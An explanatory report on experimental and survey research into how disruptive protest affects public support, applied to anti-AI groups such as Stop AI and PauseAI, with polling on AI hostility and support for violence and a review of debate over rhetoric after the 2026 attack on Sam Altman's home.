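In a protest experiment, researchers write several versions of a news story. In one, activists march peacefully, and in another, the same activists make the same demands but block a road. A computer randomly assigns each participant a version to read, so the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If those who read about the blockade like the activists less, the blockade is very probably the reason. Researchers can't be as sure about the effects of a historical event, such as a riot in 1968.

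Participants then answer questions about the group that protested, its cause and the policies it wants. Their opinions of each can change independently. For example, a driver stuck behind a blockade may come to hate the activists and still want a carbon tax. People who argue about whether a protest "backfired" often misunderstand each other because one is talking about support for the group and the other about support for the policy.

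### The activist's dilemma

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) is the best-known work of this kind. It includes six experiments with 3,399 participants in total, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020). Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the researchers recruited people across the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The protest stories used in the experiments covered causes on the left and the right, including animal rights and opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump. The researchers called a protest extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so blocking a highway counted.

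Extreme protest lowered support for the movement in all six experiments. It also lowered support for the movement's central cause in five of them.

In one experiment, participants read about an invented animal rights group called Free the Vulnerable. Its members either marched peacefully or took milder or more extreme illegal action, such as breaking into an animal testing facility. In an early draft of the paper, average support for the group was 3.07 after the march, 2.60 after the milder illegal protest and 2.62 after the more extreme one. Breaking the law reduced support, but the more extreme protest didn't reduce it further, though participants identified with the group less at each step.

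Feinberg and colleagues think moral judgment explains the pattern. People who saw a protest as immoral felt less emotional connection to the activists, identified with them less and so supported them less. Sharing the activists' politics did little to prevent this. *Activist's Dilemma*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that conservatives turned against anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic, and liberals turned against anti-Trump protesters who held up cars on the way to a rally.

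Activists don't seem to expect this. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they believed such tactics would increase public support.

Protesters face a dilemma because the tactics that put off the public also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. The experiments measured only the loss of support and relied on other research for evidence of the benefits. James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that an experiment gives a march and a blockade the same audience, whereas in real life many more people hear about the blockade.

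His objection depends on what people would have thought if they had not read about a protest. If a blockade wins over some readers, but fewer than a march does, a bigger audience can make up the difference, but a bigger audience makes things worse if the blockade drives readers away. Researchers need a control group that reads about no protest to find out which is true.

### The group, the cause and the policy

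*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, includes such a control group, and its results count against Ozden's argument. Compared with the control group, people who read about extreme protests were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less in favor of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These differences were larger when the protests were more extreme.

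Other experiments also found that disruptive protest lowers support for the group responsible, but their results differ on whether it lowers support for the cause or the policy. Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain, some of whom read about activists blockading and spray-painting a property. Support for those activists fell, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider climate movement or its cause, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

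Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, described a climate protest to 1,700 people. On a scale from 1 to 11, support for the protesters' actions averaged 8.0 when they left the road open and 5.9 when they blocked it. In another version, members of the public acted as vigilantes against the protesters, and support averaged 5.6. Unlike civil rights marchers in the 1960s, these activists gained no sympathy from rough treatment.

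Asking people directly how a protest affected them can be misleading. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said that tactics such as stopping traffic reduced their support for efforts against climate change, and 13% said these tactics increased it. But when the researchers reminded a random subset of respondents of these protests, their beliefs about human-caused climate change did not shift. Some of the 46% may have just meant that they disliked the protesters. However, people can accept climate science and still become less supportive of a carbon tax, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on support for climate policy.

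Most of these studies use short invented stories. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a more realistic test in Britain. The researchers collected every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew a random sample of 100, weighted toward articles with more readers. Participants read shortened versions, some with photographs. The effects on their attitudes to the environment were weak and mostly positive.

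Support may also depend on which news outlet covers a protest and on who is protesting. In another British experiment, sample BBC coverage of an Extinction Rebellion protest raised support for activism, while sample Daily Mail coverage lowered it. De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem found that Dutch participants were more supportive of the same protest action when the group behind it opposed environmental policy than when the group favored it.

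A disruptive group is therefore likely to become less popular. Any loss of support for the policy it wants is probably smaller, and several studies did not find one.

### Whether militants help moderates

A protest group can make itself unpopular and still increase support for more moderate groups in its movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments that tested this. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the activist's dilemma.

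In the first experiment, 1,116 people, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents, read about two animal rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals and using animal products. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, doused streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group that held peaceful demonstrations, so any difference in how people rated that group had to come from what they had read about the first.

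The second experiment had the same design, with 1,656 participants and two climate groups. The researchers publicly recorded their predictions before collecting data. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels from cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

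In both experiments, radical tactics by the first group increased support for the second. Support for the peaceful animal rights group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Support for the peaceful climate group rose from 69.31 to 73.15 on a 100-point scale, and people also became more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions. The effect did not depend on which party people supported. This is likely because a group that holds marches looks more reasonable next to one that throws bottles. Support for climate policies and for broader animal rights goals did not change.

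Radical demands did not increase support for the moderate group in either experiment, and they were very unpopular. In the animal rights experiment, radical demands reduced support for the group that made them by 1.93 points, and radical tactics reduced it by 0.95. The moderate group gained only 0.24 points from those tactics, about a quarter of what the radical group lost. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to their mission statements.

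If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's blockades might do PauseAI some good, but its more radical demands would not.

The design may have exaggerated the benefit. Participants read about the militants and then immediately about the moderates, which makes a contrast easy to notice. The researchers acknowledge that with a longer gap, participants might have blended the two groups together. No participants read about the moderate group alone, so the study shows that moderates do better alongside a militant group than alongside another moderate one, but not that they do better than they would with no other group present.

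### About four people in a hundred

In the climate experiment, the peaceful group's average rose by 3.84 points. The standard deviation of individual answers, the usual measure of their spread, was about 28 points. Dividing 3.84 by 28 gives an effect size of 0.14, below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small.

If anyone who gives the group more than 50 points counts as a supporter, and the scores follow a bell curve, then a rise in the average from 69.31 to 73.15 increases the number of supporters from about 76 people in 100 to about 80. So the militants' tactics turn roughly four people in a hundred into supporters of the peaceful group, though the true number could be anywhere from one to seven because of chance variation in the averages.

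This is an approximation because scores can't go above 100, so the real distribution is not a neat bell curve. A different cutoff would also give a slightly different answer. Four is the net change, so some people may have moved the other way.

Other studies could easily miss an effect this small, which may be why they disagree. The preprint with the control group found no sign that extreme protests helped a more moderate climate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found mixed results when participants read fake newspaper articles. A radical flank increased support for moderates in the British experiment, about cuts to sustainable catering at a university (485 people). In the American one, about fracking (455 people), it reduced support for the radicals instead.

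### Just Stop Oil on the motorway

Over a working week in November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, used the protest to look for a radical flank effect outside an experiment. Social Change Lab, which carried out the study, knew the dates in advance, so the polling company YouGov could survey 1,741 people three days before the blockade began and 1,415 of them again in the two weeks after it started.

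The survey asked about Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, and about policies close to the activists' own demands. The *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* include whether the government should stop granting new oil and gas licenses and pay for home insulation.

People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil between the two surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth and 0.14 points more identification with it. Support for climate policies also rose, but no more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown. Their support rose slightly less than everyone else's, by an amount that could easily be chance.

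This is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody assigned people at random to hear about the blockade. Those who noticed it may have been following the news more closely, which that week was full of COP27, the United Nations climate summit that opened the day before the protest. Social Change Lab replies that if interest in the summit explained the result, people who were more aware of Just Stop Oil would also have been more supportive of climate policies, and they were not. That is reasonable, but the summit could still have improved people's opinion of environmental charities without changing their views on oil licenses.

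Social Change Lab's write-up translates the rise in support for Friends of the Earth, from 50.3% to 52.9%, into 1.75 million people. But even if greater awareness of Just Stop Oil does cause more support, most of that rise came from something else. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. At 0.09 points of support per point of awareness, that would increase support by about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06 that the survey recorded.

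Social Change Lab also has ties to the kind of activism it studies. Ozden, who co-wrote the study, worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and the lab has since received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, which finances disruptive protest. The lab registered its analysis plan beforehand and published its data, which limits how far any sympathy could have affected the result.

The study is still much better evidence than an anecdote, because the researchers chose the protest before it happened and measured the same people twice. Either side can find an anecdote that supports it, such as a furious driver or a new donor.

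### Violence

The experiments provide little evidence about serious violence. The closest examples are in Simpson and colleagues' stories, which included advocacy of violence against farmers and stones thrown at cars. Even then, the moderate groups gained support. Nobody seems to have tested reactions to a firebomb at an executive's home or shots fired at a councilman's door.

Outside experiments, the opposite has happened. The Barcelona riots reduced support for the 15-M movement, although it had not organized them. One difference is that participants in an experiment read separate descriptions of the two groups and can easily tell who did what. In Barcelona, people had to work that out from the news, and many apparently didn't. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit to moderates could shrink or reverse if a movement's opponents persuade the public that the moderates and radicals are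 one group.

PauseAI is exposed to this problem because a hostile commentator can use Daniel Moreno-Gama's posts on its chat server to connect it with the attack on Sam Altman's home. Its public statement distancing itself from him may help. According to the contrast theory, a moderate group that openly separates itself from militants should look more different from them, but these experiments did not test that prediction.

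### Repeated protest

Participants usually read one story and answer questions within minutes. A real campaign lasts for years, and annoyance might build up or wear off.

Social Change Lab has some evidence that backlash against disruptive protest fades. In 2023 the animal rights group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's most famous horse race. Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest* describes polls taken just before the race, just after it and six months later. Immediately afterward, people who knew about the protest were less likely to agree that society's relationship with animals is broken. The organization's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* says that this backlash did not last, and cautions against using the organization's own short-term experiments to predict long-term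 opinion. However, Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* notes that the polls questioned different people each time, so they can't show whether any individual's attitude recovered.

This evidence covers how long the effect of a single protest lasts, but not how repeated blockades affect people who already resented the earlier ones. Just Stop Oil kept up its disruption for about three years without turning the British public against climate policy in general, but its effect on support for the climate movement is less clear.

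### A cause people already half support

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but few have done anything about it. A protest could move people who already agree to act, or put off those who agree only weakly.

The Just Stop Oil survey contains hints of both. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for climate policies among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who didn't. This pattern was clear in comparisons of different people at the same time, but too weak to be statistically significant in changes in the same people over time. It may therefore mostly reflect opinions people held before the blockade.

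Dasch and colleagues found that observers who sympathized with a cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics than others did, so sympathy doesn't make people tolerant of every tactic. Willer and his coauthors think extreme protest is unlikely to change minds about a cause the public has debated for decades, such as abortion. Most people have thought about AI policy for only a few years, so their views may be easier to move in either direction. That makes results from climate protests an unreliable guide to how people will react to protests about AI.

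### No experiment on AI protest

There appears to be no published experiment on how people react to protests against AI companies, including those by PauseAI and Stop AI. Social Change Lab wrote in its Manifund proposal for research funding, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilize people around AI governance.

The closest experiments tested messages about AI. In March 2026 Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a separate test with 1,063 people, extinction was again the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and harm to children did best. Stop AI's newer emphasis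 on jobs and surveillance therefore looks sensible. But the tests did not measure whether blocking a door makes any of these messages more or less persuasive.

The radical flank effect may be weaker for AI than for climate, because it only works on people who have heard of both the radical group and the moderate one. By the end of the M25 blockade, 92% of Britons said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth has been campaigning for half a century. Stop AI is tiny by comparison. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where the public can easily tell the radicals from the moderates.

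Stop AI's choice of target may limit the harm. Social Change Lab found no damage to support for climate policy after an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign in April 2022, and suggested this was because activists blocked oil depots rather than ordinary drivers. Chaining an office door inconveniences even fewer members of the public than blocking a depot.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell one group about the blockade of OpenAI, a second about the march through King's Cross and a third about no protest at all, then ask all three what they think of Stop AI, PauseAI and a law to pause AI development. For comparison, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants in Britain and the United States for its message experiments.

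## What surveys show about anger at AI and support for violence

Most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI, and opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026. Very few say political violence is justified, and the true share is probably even smaller. No published poll seems to have asked whether attacks on AI executives or data centers are justified, so any estimate of support for such attacks has to come from questions about other kinds of violence.

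### How many people are hostile to AI

A poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said AI was developing too fast (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026).

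Answers about extinction depend more on the wording. In a Quinnipiac University poll that September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That group could include people who put the chance at one in a hundred. The same month, Politico's pollster asked 2,064 adults to choose from a range of risk levels. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the headlines that week, which may have raised these percentages.

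Few people want to end AI development altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults in its September poll wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it. In Politico's poll, 48% favored a pause to reduce the risks and 31% wanted development to continue. PauseAI is therefore much closer to public opinion than Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban.

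Americans also give more negative than positive answers to broader questions about AI. Our World in Data, a research publication, found this in all five surveys it compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

Data centers lost support during the year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 61% of Americans opposed new ones in their area in June and July, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans were opposed, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Gallup's figure may be higher partly because its question specified an "AI data center." A New York Times/Siena poll in September asked about building data centers in general and found 61% opposed and 34% in favor (Cawley, 2026, *Surprise surprise, AI data centers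 are still incredibly unpopular across the US*).

Some of this opposition may not be very firm. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think data centers are mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30% in January to 49% in August. But 12% had never heard of data centers, and between 18% and 32% weren't sure about each of the five effects Pew asked about.

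Many Americans have no opinion of the people who run AI companies. According to Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), 31% of adults said they didn't know who Altman was less than two weeks after the firebomb attack on his home. Another 28% had an unfavorable view of him, 18% had a favorable one, and the rest were neutral.

Younger adults seem much harsher in a CNBC/Generation Lab survey of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34. About 70% didn't trust Altman to act responsibly on AI, and about 76% didn't trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. But the figures for Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, add up to 100%, with 35% trusting him and 65% distrusting him. Respondents apparently couldn't say they had never heard of him, so some of the distrust may only be unfamiliarity.

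### The age gap

New technologies usually appeal most to the young. With AI, the young are more hostile than the old on several measures.

| Opinion | Date (2026) | Youngest adults | Oldest adults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | September | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) | Pointer |
| Opposed to new data centers in their area | June–July | 70% (under 30) | 57% (65 and over) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
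| Data centers are mostly bad for the environment | July–August | 64% (18–29) | 42% (65 and over) | Pew Research Center |

A Gallup survey of Generation Z (people now in their teens and twenties) released in March 2026 found that 31% felt angry about AI, up from 22% in the previous survey. The share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026).

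Worry about work probably explains much of young people's anger at AI. In the CNBC survey, 45% expected AI to hurt their careers and 10% expected it to help. When asked who should control AI, 40% chose the federal government, 36% chose an independent expert body, and 8% wanted no regulation. Most of these young people want AI to be regulated, and ordinary politics can meet that demand.

### Cheering on social media

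Many commenters on TikTok and similar platforms played down or justified the attacks of April 2026, according to *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Some compared the suspects to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. CNN's Clare Duffy found similar reactions and cited a Reddit user, quoted in The Week's *AI*, who predicted that violence would become "much more common." Roytburg (2026), *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman’s house*, describes the reaction as a generational divide.

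Pollsters try to give everyone in a population a known chance of being asked, or at least adjust their results to resemble that population, whereas commenters select themselves. Suppose a million people watch a video about the attack, 2,000 of them comment, and 1,500 of those express approval. Approval in the comments is 75%, but the approving commenters are only 0.15% of the audience. The viewers who didn't comment might be appalled, indifferent or quietly pleased.

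The platforms also distort how public opinion appears. They tend to promote comments that get a strong reaction, and one person can post many times. Commenters may live in other countries or not be human, and some are joking. People who think it is wrong to throw a firebomb at someone's house may see no need to say so.

The Soufan Center called social media posts supporting the attack on Altman's home "limited but notable" and found far fewer than after Thompson's killing. It also found that most of the violent online rhetoric about AI threatened data centers, though it often targeted local officials too.

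The posts still matter because someone thinking about an attack is more likely to read them than a polling report, and could conclude that the public would be grateful.

### What people say about violence

In the poll closest in time to the attack on Altman, *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,115 adult citizens from April 27 to 30. Asked "Is it ever justified for politicians to call for violence against their political enemies?", 5% said it sometimes is, 84% said never and 11% weren't sure. This question is about politicians' words, so it is a poor substitute for one about a firebomb. Support for political violence in general then fell across the political spectrum before the November elections, according to Dolan's *Support for political violence drops across the board* (2026).

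Other polls give much higher figures for young people. McCaffree and Saide, in *Support for Political Violence Among Americans*, put support at around one in three among Generation Z and millennials. Claremont McKenna College's *Fall 2025 Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) reports that 39% of the 18- to 29-year-olds polled accepted political violence in at least one situation. The most widely accepted situation was a government violating individual rights, at 28%, while only 12% accepted violence over a fraudulent election.

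A person who says violence is acceptable when the government violates people's rights may be thinking of the American Revolution or an imaginary dictatorship, so their answer is very weak evidence of what they think about shooting at a councilman's door.

The most worrying precedent is a December 2024 Emerson College poll about Thompson's killing. Political Wire (2024) reports that 17% of voters found the killer's actions acceptable and 68% found them unacceptable. Among younger voters, 41% found them acceptable and 40% unacceptable. The question was about the real killing of a corporate executive, so vague wording can't explain the result. Some respondents may have used their answer to complain about health insurance, and polls usually include too few young people for a precise estimate. Random answers would also produce an even split. Still, it would be rash to assume that almost no respondents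 would call the killing of an AI executive acceptable.

### Careless answers

*Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) examines why polls find so much support for violence, as high as 44% in some earlier surveys. The researchers ran four experiments with 4,904 people in total. They asked about specific incidents instead of using vague questions, and checked whether respondents had paid attention. People who failed the check were much more likely to call the violence justified. The researchers' median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with a median of 18.5% across earlier estimates. Nearly everyone wanted the attackers to face criminal charges.

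People who answer survey questions at random can make support for violence look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about violence on a five-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support." If 100 of them are in a hurry and pick at random, about 40 will choose one of the two supportive answers. If true support among the other 900 is 1%, that adds nine people. The poll would show 49 supporters, or about 5%, though about four-fifths of them had picked their answer at random.

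The same carelessness barely affects estimates of common opinions. If one in ten people in the AP-NORC poll had chosen at random among "too fast," "about right" and "too slow," the share answering "too fast" would have been about 67% among the attentive respondents, compared with 64% overall. So polls can measure widespread worry about AI fairly well and still be unreliable about rare support for violence.

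Random answers can also create an age gap. Suppose true support among attentive people is 1% at every age, but 20% of young respondents and 5% of older ones answer at random. The same five-point question would then show support of about 9% among the young and 3% among the old.

This is a realistic concern with opt-in surveys, which recruit people online, often for small rewards. In one such survey, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, according to The Nation's *Why the Establishment Loves Smearing Young People as Antisemites*. Good Authority describes a more serious example, a 2023 opt-in poll for The Economist in which about a fifth of Americans under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a panel recruited by random sampling, the figure was 3%.

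Asking about several situations makes the error larger. Someone who answers five yes-or-no questions at random has a 97% chance of saying yes at least once. A headline figure for people who accept violence in "at least one" case can therefore include almost every careless respondent.

Vague survey wording misleads even people who read carefully. In September 2025, the political scientist Ryan Kennedy retested two of YouGov's questions about violence on 502 Americans and used an AI interviewer to ask them what they meant (Kennedy 2025, *Support for Violence in the U.S.*). Kennedy found that about 3% supported violence when asked directly. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from the institute at Ohio State University where Kennedy works, contrasts this research with a poll in which 24% said violence is justified in some instances. In an earlier survey, Kennedy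 asked whether "the use of force" was justified to remove President Trump from office, and some respondents had legal methods in mind.

Polls could also understate support for violence, because people who approve of it may not admit it to a stranger. Online surveys reduce this problem because there is no interviewer, but they don't eliminate it.

A good poll on support for anti-AI violence would describe one act, such as setting fire to an executive's gate while people are inside the house, and ask whether the attacker should go to prison. It would also include an attention check and enough young respondents to report their answers separately. Repeating the same question every few months would be especially useful, because careless answers should inflate apparent support by a similar amount each time and leave the trend visible.

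### Who will act

Even an accurate poll could not identify a future attacker. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If 1% truly thought attacks on AI executives were justified, that would be 2.7 million people, almost none of whom have attacked anyone. The 17% who told Politico's pollster that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity would be more than 45 million people. Either most of them don't believe it the way Daniel Moreno-Gama apparently did, or believing it very rarely leads to violence.

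Attackers are also too rare to appear in a sample. Pew's survey about data centers had 10,548 respondents. If 100 people in the country were ready to commit an attack, pollsters would need to repeat a survey of that size about 250 times to expect to reach one of them, and that person would probably not tell the truth.

McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, found no coordinated campaign behind the two April attacks. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian summary of the study, his main worry is that some opponents of AI may come to see violence as legitimate and necessary, rather than that opposition is growing. A national poll could detect such a change if it became common, but not if only a handful of people changed their minds.

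Abrams (2026) notes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that many of Ron Gibson's constituents in Indianapolis vocally opposed the data center, but only one person attacked his home. A survey of the neighborhood the week before would have found many angry people, but it could not have shown which of them, if any, had a gun and planned to use it. Friends and relatives who hear someone talk about an attack have much better information about who might carry one out.

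## Whether the language of AI leaders and critics encourages violence

A few hours after the firebomb attack on his home in April 2026, Sam Altman published an essay in which he wondered about the power of words. Within days, a White House adviser blamed the attack on people who warn of extinction from AI, and other commentators blamed the AI companies for frightening the public. Almost everyone accused people they already disagreed with. Nobody produced evidence that a particular statement had motivated Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the attack.

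### Who blamed whom

Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the rhetoric of people who want to pause or stop AI was "out of control" and had always had the potential to cause violence, The Straits Times reported. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, said "the doomers," a common name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, should look hard at what they had "helped incite," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went furthest, holding that people who preach an apocalypse are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, according to a summary in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

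Nirit Weiss-Blatt had already blamed "AI Doomerism" for Sam Kirchner's behavior. She told Goldman that when people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting extinction is imminent, "young, anxious followers" can become radicalized even if nobody calls for violence. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known writers on the danger of superintelligence and a coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US never advocates violence. Weiss-Blatt's argument is more plausible than Andreessen's because it concerns how vulnerable people react, whatever the speaker intends.

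Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said a week after the attack that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and such ideas "do have consequences." Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, quotes him criticizing two extremes: people who promise a life of painting watercolors by the beach, and doomers with a "dark view of humanity." He wanted the industry to explain better how AI would benefit families. But some of the most alarming forecasts had come from the industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, had predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months.

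Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about the Luddites and modern technology, blamed AI executives for the whole backlash against AI, which includes voters throwing out local politicians who approved data centers. According to The Week, he wrote that the executives had warned they were building something that would automate millions of jobs and "might literally end humanity," yet seemed shocked that people had listened. His account fits the broader anger well, but it doesn't explain why one person threw a firebomb when millions of others who heard the same executives did not.

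Some extremism researchers also point to the industry. In July, Combs (2026) reported in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that experts, including Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada, argue that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. In elDiarioAR's Spanish-language report *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico*, researchers attribute anti-tech extremism to a combination of change that people feel is forced on them, the story of an existential threat, and companies that answer to nobody. This is an informed interpretation of a small number of cases, and it puts some of the blame on both the industry and its critics.

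Others rejected both accusations and argued that someone who believes a warning is true should state it carefully. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, publicly disagreed with Lehane. According to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*, he thought a few bad actors may have encouraged the violence, but that it was "bad for the public discourse to lump all AI critics together" and suggest they shouldn't voice concerns. PauseAI argued that frightened people look for something to do and, without organized, peaceful movements, would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Agustín Covarrubias, who codirects Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told reporters that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community, but that the community should work continuously to prevent radicalization.

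### Altman's essay and his earlier warnings

Altman posted his essay on the afternoon of April 10 with a photograph of his family, which he hoped might discourage the next attacker. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reproduces much of it. "Words have power too," he wrote, before mentioning an "incendiary article" about him from a few days earlier, a long New Yorker profile that questioned his honesty. He didn't say outright that the article had caused the attack, but he wrote that someone had told him it made things more dangerous for him, that he had brushed this aside, and that he now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives."

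Most readers took this as an accusation. Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) called the implied link unsubstantiated. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama had prepared for weeks, so an article published a few days before the attack can't have given him the idea. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, also doubted the link and guessed that the trigger was anxiety about Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic. That guess has a similar timing problem, because Anthropic announced Mythos the same week. Still, either the article or the announcement could have hardened a decision he had already made.

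Altman soon said he regretted his choice of words in that passage. That withdraws "incendiary," and perhaps the implied blame, but he stood by the essay's wider closing appeal for everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics." He also conceded to his critics that fear and anxiety about AI are "justified" and that a few laboratories shouldn't make the most important decisions about the future.

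In Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, the technology journalist Casey Newton found the call for calm hollow because Altman had spent a decade warning about AI. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he compared his work to the Manhattan Project. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, asked why, if these warnings are true, people shouldn't be expected to panic, though nonviolently.

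The remark protesters quote most often comes from Altman's January 2023 interview with the investor newsletter StrictlyVC. He said that the best outcome from AI was almost too good to describe and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us." He added that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse. He was describing one end of a range of outcomes, not making a forecast. Protesters usually omit that context, but it would not reassure many people, since Altman was building the technology at the time.

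Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* argues that such warnings were as much a sales tactic as a sincere prediction. Saying that a product might end the world does make it sound powerful. But Altman made his 2015 statement months before he helped found OpenAI, so it can't have been an advertisement for the company's models. If he and his colleagues were sincere, asking them to stop their warnings would mean asking them to hide a danger from the public.

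### Yudkowsky and the airstrikes

Critics who accuse doomers of encouraging violence often cite an article Yudkowsky wrote for Time magazine in March 2023. He thought the six-month pause proposed in that month's open letter was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He argued that if a country defied the ban, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wrote that preventing extinction from AI should take priority over preventing a nuclear war, and that allied countries should accept some risk of one.

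In his *Time* article, Yudkowsky was describing what governments should do to enforce an agreement, and he mentioned an airstrike without naming a weapon. Yudkowsky (2026) complains that opponents have since invented quotations in which he calls for "nuking datacenters." That essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, specifies a conventional missile. He is right that he did not write what the invented quotations claim, but the article's passage about nuclear war helps explain why many readers remember it as more warlike than an arms control proposal.

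In the 2026 essay, which he wrote after the attack on Altman's home, he argues that the force behind a law should be predictable, so that anyone can avoid it by obeying, whereas nobody knows how to avoid a firebomb. He wants Altman to face a law against building superintelligence and otherwise to fear neither violence "nor fire in the night."

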